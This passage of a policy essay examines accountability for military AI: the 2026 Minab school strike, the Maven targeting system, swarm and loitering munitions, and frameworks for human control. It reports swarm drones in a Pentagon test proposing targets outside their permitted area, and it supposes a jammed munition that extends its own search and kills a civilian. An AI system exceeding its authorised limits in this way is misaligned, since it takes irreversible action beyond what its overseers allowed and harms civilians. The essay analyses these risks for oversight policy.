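Later reviews should have offered chances to catch the mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual procedure for a fixed target. Military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's target list, which has been built up over decades. Reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone asked for this comparison in Minab. A reviewer who saw only the old label and one recent picture might not have found anything odd.

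In March, the strike looked mainly like a mistake by analysts who had failed to update a list. In July, commanders began to look more responsible. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored repeated warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

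If this is true, the commanders knew they were relying on stale information, much like the commander in the invented case who had read about crane trucks and launched anyway. They may still not have known about the school. The sources are anonymous, and their accounts don't establish the exact wording of the alert for this site or who saw it. But the commanders still had a duty to take precautions, and it's hard to argue that a check was not feasible when the software was prompting for one. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March, before the reports about the warnings, that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

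### Whether AI contributed

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether AI, including the Maven Smart System, had identified the school as a target. Maven combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data, and can suggest and rank targets for people to approve. It included Anthropic's Claude, which Albergotti says summarised documents.

Most of the evidence suggests that people, not software, first put the site on a target list. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who build such lists and said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on file. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause. A school that people wrongly labelled as part of a base years ago can be selected as a target without AI.

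Software can still make an old mistake more dangerous. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. If Maven used the old label, it could have repeated the mistake and ranked the school as a high-priority target. No public evidence shows whether the school was among the targets that Claude reportedly suggested on the first day.

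Maven also increased the pace, helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. If an analyst needs two hours to compare a site with recent images and search for public information about it, checking 100 sites would take about eight analysts working two 12-hour shifts each, and 1,000 would take more than 80. An army that buys the faster software without adding analysts has in effect decided to check less. Errors already on the target list also affect more strikes each day. If one entry in 500 is wrong, a day with 100 strikes has about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one wrong target, while a day with 1,000 will include two on average.

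In September, Bloomberg published the first report that the Pentagon's own investigators saw AI as part of the problem. It cited officials involved in an unreleased internal review, who said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan (2026) relays these findings in a partisan newsletter, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates them, because AI was one of several factors and the Pentagon hasn't publicly blamed anything.

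"Overreliance" could mean that analysts skipped a check because they assumed the software had done it, or that commanders trusted a target because it appeared in Maven. The army would need to fix its procedures in the first case and its approval of strikes in the second. Without access to the review, outsiders can't tell which happened, or whether the school would have been hit anyway.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare far more images and documents than people can. That seems fair for software that someone has set to look for changes, but the argument is less reassuring about software that suggests targets from a database. It is quite possible that the military relied on AI too much for speed and used it too little for checking.

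Congress hasn't cleared this up. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* apparently describes the same hearing. It lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and identifies none as a serving official who could explain how staff had checked the school. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, had said earlier that Congress didn't know enough about the Pentagon's use of AI to tell whether a person always approves a strike. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he told NOTUS (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*).

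### An inquiry that stayed secret

Officials involved in the inquiry said they knew within hours that the military had hit the school, according to the Iranian state outlet PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026). An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence of this almost immediately. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible.

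As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts, normally from the DIA, examine all available intelligence. Cohen reports two explanations. One official said that a separate inquiry by a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace this stage. Another source said that the Pentagon was "in damage control", and that its leaders remembered the DIA's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites a year earlier, which had contradicted Trump's claims. The agency's director lost his job after that assessment.

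The general, whom the Pentagon hasn't named, submitted findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May the command's head said that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July an official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed more study. That is plausible for an error in a list that old, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't publish the unclassified summary that about two dozen senators had requested. Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a report since.

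Choosing a general from outside Central Command was meant to keep the inquiry independent, but the command whose officers prepared the target received the findings and could withhold them. Fogarty's inquiry had a similar conflict of interest, yet the government published a redacted version of his report within two months. None of the reports on Minab mentions anyone being disciplined for the strike.

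Several groups should account for their part in the strike. Analysts left the old label in place, officials ran databases that didn't share a colleague's note, and others cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings made the decision closest to the strike and could have delayed it. Some Tomahawks can be retargeted in flight, so the last chance to divert the missile may have come after launch, but nobody would have used that chance without knowing about the school.

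Outsiders can investigate only part of the strike. Iran controls the site and has reasons to present the evidence selectively. Journalists and Amnesty International have used satellite images, video and interviews to establish what the building was and what happened there. The International Criminal Court would normally have no jurisdiction, because neither Iran nor the United States is a member.

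The targeting records should be much better evidence than the remains of a drone. The platform that issued the warnings runs on computers far from the explosion, and it may well have recorded who saw each alert and who overrode it. If so, Central Command could probably identify within a day which officers to question. The children's families can't, because the armed force that fired the missile holds all the evidence they would need.

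## How accountability changes with the system and the situation

The Pentagon may well have a record of who saw each warning about the school in Minab, whereas the drone in Zaporizhzhia left some wreckage but no record of who was involved. Much of the difference comes from the kind of weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues against debating "military AI" as a single thing, because an objection to one type of system often doesn't apply to another. It adds that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on the setting and the limits on use than on the system itself. Accountability varies in the same way. A commander might have a good explanation for launching a munition over a desert but none for launching it over a market.

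### What changes the answer

The person who made the last human decision could still have stopped the attack, but may have known almost nothing about the target. Investigators therefore also need to find the last informed decision, the latest one made by somebody who knew enough to judge the attack. If the same person made both decisions, it is fairly clear whom to summon. Seven features of the system and the situation can separate the two decisions or make them harder to prove.

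One factor is the time between the decision and the impact, because the information behind the decision goes out of date. The munition in the invented case searches 25 square kilometres, which could be a square five kilometres wide. A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour crosses that in six minutes, so the traffic that the planner counted could be completely replaced six times during a 40-minute search. Much less can change in the ten seconds a drone takes to fly its last 200 metres at 20 metres a second.

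A working communications link gives the operator a chance to stop an attack and gives investigators a record of it, and jamming takes away both. Armies can sometimes avoid this by using fibre-optic drones, which have no radio link to jam. These now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026) in *20% to 70%*. Their cables add weight and can snag, so they don't suit every mission. Still, when a unit sends a radio-controlled drone into heavy jamming, somebody has usually accepted that it may lose its link, and that person can explain why.

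In crowded places it is harder to know what an autonomous weapon will encounter. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, thinks such weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, but not in a street where a figure at a window might be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. The platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The case is weak evidence that human judgement prevents mistakes, since good soldiers with good information made this one. It is better evidence about accountability, because Ramos immediately told the commander whose decision it had been, and no inquiry was needed to establish that.

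Accountability also depends on whether the targets are people or objects. A commander can judge with some confidence before launch whether a military radar is a lawful target, but a soldier can surrender within seconds. When a weapon attacks soldiers, investigators therefore need to know what its sensors detected just before the attack.

If the software keeps learning in use, nobody can have tested the exact version that made the attack, and the explosion may destroy that version. When several weapons interact, testers also have to consider how the weapons affect each other, and the number of pairs rises quickly, from ten with five drones to 231 with 22. Each additional state involved has its own rules, courts and secrets, and can withhold its part of the evidence.

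### Six kinds of system

On a warship, the officer who switches a close-in gun to automatic makes the last informed decision, because that officer can know which aircraft and boats are nearby. A sailor may still be able to stop the gun, but has little time to judge whether to, since a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. The crew can agree beforehand when to use automatic mode and which directions to exclude, for instance while a friendly helicopter is landing. The sea and sky vary less than a street, so testers can repeat realistic approaches many times. If the ship survives and its systems were recording, there will be evidence of what happened.

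With a loitering munition, the commander usually makes the last informed decision at launch, relying on the planner's estimate. If there is a video link, the operator makes that decision instead, but only if the image is clear enough and arrives early enough to judge.

Some drones guide themselves only at the end of the flight. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes Ukrainian drones that pilots fly by hand until a neural network takes over for the last stretch. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article, describes a demonstration of similar technology by the American company Auterion. The operator zoomed in on a Cold War tank, marked five patches of pixels on its image and pressed one button. Five drones carrying chalk then flew the last 200 metres on their own. Because the operator had seen the tank and chosen it, the last human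 decision was also the last informed decision. Testers of such drones mainly have to measure how often the tracking slips from the chosen object to something beside it.

Accountability changes if the drone can choose a target itself. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone did so using a map people had drawn. In a real attack, whoever drew and approved such a map would have to explain what it included. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says whether to let drones attack without human approval is a political decision, and he wants the company to stay out of it. A company can reasonably leave that choice to governments, but its engineers still have to answer for how well the tracking works.

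In a swarm, each drone follows fairly simple rules, but together they can behave in complex ways. In June 2026, drones in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition, had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. According to InternetUA, some of them proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area. A defence official thought they had fallen back on earlier training, which had taught them to look for white Toyota pickups in a desert. Human commanders rejected the targets, which is encouraging, but the article doesn't report how many wrong proposals people accepted or how long they had to decide. The proposals outside the permitted area are also worrying, because a program can check a position on a map far more easily than it can recognize a truck.

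The Pentagon has not found one company that can do everything it needs, and it expects several to work together. If one supplies the recognition software and another the radio links, each can blame the other for a mistake. The Pentagon would therefore need to test the combined system and name an official who accepts it.

Armies also want swarms because they are short of people. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian unit has one operator control a raid by five bombers to save manpower. If all five reached their targets within two minutes, the operator would have 24 seconds for each. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a better arrangement for cargo drones. They take off one after another, and the operator switches between them and takes manual control only in the final minutes. If they also arrive one after another, the operator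 can give each one proper attention. An army could require the same spacing for bombers, and the officer who shortened it would be responsible for leaving the operator too little time.

Longo discusses swarms that take over tasks when sensors suggest that the operator is overloaded. The log would then have to record who or what had each task at every moment. Otherwise a board might blame the operator for failing to check a target that the software had already removed from their screen.

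With a targeting support system, the officer who approves the target makes the last informed decision, provided the officer really checks the target. Wood and colleagues mention automation bias and action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing. Both could lead an officer to approve too readily. Wood and colleagues also show how much these systems differ. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines data from satellites, radars, social media and other sources, so an investigator would have to find out which source was wrong. Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine, claims to have two billion images of faces from Russian social media. Even a correct match establishes only a person's identity, not whether they are a soldier or have surrendered. The server logs should survive a strike. Testers can plant errors among the suggested targets and count how many the staff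 reject.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* defines an autonomous cyber weapon as one that chooses its targets from a state-authorised set and attacks them without a person approving each action. The people who authorise its release therefore make the last informed decision, though they may know very little about where it will go. NotPetya, a destructive program that first spread through Ukrainian tax software in 2017, had no built-in stop mechanism and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries.

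The paper scores eleven such operations on how well the state could understand, predict, override and audit them, and how much time it had to intervene. Override counts for 30 per cent of the total score, and no operation scored above 0.61 out of 1 on it. Ten of the eleven scored 0.35 or less on auditing. These numbers are rough judgements, as the paper acknowledges. For example, NotPetya scores 0.29 for override, although a weapon with no way to abort should score zero under the paper's own criteria. Correcting that would move NotPetya from the middle of the ranking to the bottom, but it would strengthen the conclusion that people had too little control.

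After a cyberattack, copies of the program may survive on thousands of computers, but they may not show who released it. This matters for state responsibility because a military cyber command acts for the state, but criminals or a company may not. If criminals or a company released the program, a claimant may have to prove that the state effectively controlled their operation, because funding and equipping them is not enough to make the state responsible.

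The paper proposes that states be responsible for whatever an autonomous cyber weapon does within its authorised limits. A state could escape responsibility only by proving both that the weapon's control score had been high enough and that the harm came from an action outside those limits. This exception seems too generous, because victims of a weapon that exceeded its limits would get nothing from the state if it had given the weapon a high enough score.

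The table compares the six kinds of system.

| System | Last informed decision | What people can agree beforehand | What testers can measure | Evidence likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in ship defence | The officer who switches on automatic mode | When to use it and which directions to exclude | Hits and false alarms in realistic approaches | The ship's recordings |
| Loitering munition | The commander at launch | Area, time, target type, traffic and what happens if the link fails | Errors for each type of vehicle | Whatever it transmitted, and fragments |
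| Drone that guides itself only at the end | The operator who marks the target | Who may mark targets and what happens if tracking fails | How often tracking slips to another object | The operator's video until the link fails |
| Swarm | The commander who confirms the targets, or who launches the swarm if nobody confirms them | Total number of attacks, and what a separated drone may do | Behaviour when links fail or reports conflict | Messages stored on surviving drones |
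| Targeting support system | The officer who approves the target | Maximum age of the data and minimum time for checks | How many planted errors the staff reject | Server logs |
| Cyber weapon | The officials who authorise its release | Permitted networks, an expiry date and a way to stop it | How it spreads on an isolated copy of a network | Copies of the program, but little proof of who released it |

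### Changing one fact of the invented case

Suppose that in the invented case the munition searches open farmland, has a working video link and flies alone, and everyone involved belongs to the same army. It still destroys a civilian truck and kills its driver. Each version below changes one of those facts.

**The enemy jams the link.** The link fails 10 minutes into the search, and the munition hits the truck 15 minutes later. The operator could not have stopped it, so the person with the most to explain is whoever decided that the munition should keep searching without a link instead of crashing in an empty field. Investigators need proof of that setting, who chose it and the exact minute the link failed. They also need to know whether the commander expected jamming. If four of the last five flights in that area had lost their links, the commander couldn't reasonably have counted on the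 operator to catch mistakes.

**The search takes place over a town.** Suppose the munition mistakes one civilian truck in 1,000 for a radar vehicle. Moving the search from farmland with 50 trucks to a town with 1,000 raises the chance of at least one false match from about 5 to about 63 per cent, assuming that the munition doesn't find a real radar first and that its errors are independent. The planner who chose the town and the commander who approved the plan then have much more to explain, but the engineers may have nothing new to explain because the munition's error rate hasn't changed. The most important evidence becomes the traffic estimate and the terms on which officials approved the munition.

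In a town, even a correct match can lead to an unlawful attack. A real radar vehicle might be parked beside a queue of people, and a profile that describes only vehicles would not take the people into account. The commander would then need to show what civilian harm the staff had expected. Armed forces already restrict the same weapon differently in different places. Britain's Brimstone missile could search an area for targets by itself, but this did not suit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modified version that let a person select the target with a laser.

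**A swarm carries out the search.** Eight munitions share what they detect, and one of them may attack if two report even a weak match. Suppose each wrongly reports a match for one civilian truck in 100. If their errors were independent, a given pair would both be wrong about the same truck only once in 10,000. But two munitions that run the same software and see the truck in the same low sunlight may make the same mistake, so the real rate could be close to one in 100. The engineer who wrote the rule and the officials who accepted it should have to justify it. To prove what went wrong, investigators need the reports from both munitions, and the munitions' clocks must be synchronized. This evidence may be easier to recover than with a single munition, because the seven that didn't attack could carry copies of the messages.

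The planner's limit of one engagement also becomes harder to enforce. If jamming splits the swarm into two groups of four, each group may operate as if it still has permission to attack. The swarm could then destroy two trucks under an order that allowed only one attack. Somebody has to decide before launch which group keeps the permission, and testers have to break the links to check whether the software follows that decision.

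**The operator belongs to an allied army.** The operator now answers to two chains of command, which may have different rules on identifying a target. The warning about crane trucks may also be in a document that the munition's owner does not share with allies. In that case the operator can't fairly be blamed for missing it, and the official who withheld it has to explain why. Investigators need to know whose order the operator was following and what the operator's own government had allowed. Both states can be responsible for the same wrongful act, but each may hold only some of the records. They should agree before the mission which investigators will receive the logs, because both will be reluctant to hand over embarrassing ones afterwards.

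### Should every weapon have the same rule?

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, argue against a single rule for all weapons. They think human control has to prevent unlawful attacks when a machine fails, make accountability possible, and leave decisions about life and death to a moral agent. They describe five levels of control, adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

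1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets, following goals that people set at the start, with no further human involvement.

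Every weapon would need level 1 or 2 by default. States could agree on exceptions, each stating what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Level 3 might be enough for targets that planners had already located, or for a search in simple surroundings where a person had confirmed there were no civilians. Level 4 might be enough to defend bases or vehicles with people in them. Level 5 would never be acceptable. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or work in a swarm would be a reason for stricter control, because it makes the weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

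The default would forbid the launch in the invented case, whether the munition had a link (level 4) or not (level 5). It would also make an investigation easier, because investigators could show that the commander had broken the rule without proving what the commander intended or knew about crane trucks. The launch would have broken the rule even if the munition had hit a radar.

Amoroso and Tamburrini contrast their approach with two kinds of uniform rule. A Dutch proposal treated control at the planning stage as enough, which is lenient on weapons that search for targets over places where civilians live. A strict uniform rule would require a person to control every attack closely, including those on incoming missiles.

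Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose asking whether a commander has delegated properly rather than whether a person can intervene. They build on mission command, in which commanders explain the purpose and limits of a mission and let subordinates work out how to achieve it. The machine would take the subordinate's place, and humans would keep authority and accountability. They argue that worries about an accountability gap overlook the human decisions that always lead to a weapon's use. Such decisions always exist, but sometimes nobody who made them knew enough to deserve blame, as in the example of the engineer and the commander who each had half the knowledge.

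### Missile defence and a jammed drone

If a ship is under attack, the strict uniform rule would require a sailor to approve each shot within a few seconds, and the crew might be killed during the delay. The Dutch rule would let the gun fire without this approval, but it would also let the munition search a town.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow the gun under level 4, naming Phalanx as an example. This is sensible, but the sailor who can stop the gun in ten seconds may not have time to judge anything, so most of the accountability should stay with the officer who switched it on. Because their exception depends mainly on what the weapon defends, it could have covered the Patriot battery that shot down a Tornado while defending itself in 2003. To prevent such mistakes, the exception would need a condition about friendly and civilian aircraft nearby.

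Delegation describes the ship's gun quite well, since the captain sets the limits and the gun acts within them. But Hepworth and colleagues consider greater autonomy necessary for their model, and think a robot that can do only a few things in narrow circumstances has little to offer a commander. The gun is a counterexample. It is useful because it does one thing, and a captain can answer for it more easily because it doesn't interpret the captain's intentions.

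Whether a jammed drone may continue its attack depends on when the link failed. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones can finish an attack after jamming cuts them off from the operator. If the operator had already chosen a tank, level 1 seems satisfied and the drone may continue. A rule that required the operator to be able to stop the attack until impact would forbid this, although an artillery shell can't be stopped after firing either. But if the drone lost its link while it was still looking for a target, Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would require it to abort. The enemy could then defeat the drone by jamming it, though an army could reduce this disadvantage by using cables or by choosing targets earlier.

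Hepworth and colleagues built their model partly for situations in which communication links fail, and they illustrate it with a robot vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves the change partway through. Hepworth and colleagues regard the vehicle's decision as good initiative, and for an ambulance they may be right.

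A weapon that did the same would be alarming. Suppose the jammed munition found no radar in its 25 square kilometres and extended the search by 7 per cent, or 1.75 square kilometres, because the commander wanted to destroy radars. If it killed the truck driver in that extra strip, it would have carried out an attack that the commander never authorised and could not undo. Extending the search would also go against the UN Group's December 2025 text, which says systems should not be able to significantly change their own mission parameters without human involvement.

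Hepworth and colleagues place accountability with the military unit and its system of controls more than with one person's ability to intervene. That could protect an operator who had no real chance to stop the munition. But to question a unit, a board would still have to call particular people and find out who had allowed the software to extend its limits. The proposal requires machines to act within certified bounds, so an army could adopt it and also make the limits on attacks absolute.

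Kate Devitt's earlier version of the idea, "advance control directives", suits jamming better. The directives are modelled on the instructions patients write in case they later can't speak for themselves. A commander could sign one instructing the munition to crash in an empty field if it lost its link before anyone had chosen a target. For a jammed drone, the result would be the same as under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, and investigators would have a signed record of who made the decision.

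The default has a political weakness, because states have to agree on the exceptions. If this required consensus, as in the CCW, a government could refuse to list a type of missile defence that protects its rivals. The November 2026 conference was not a good sign, since Russia blocked even its agenda on the first day, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. An army could put the default and a list of exceptions into its own directive without waiting for a treaty. But it could also add an exception without other states' agreement whenever the default became inconvenient.
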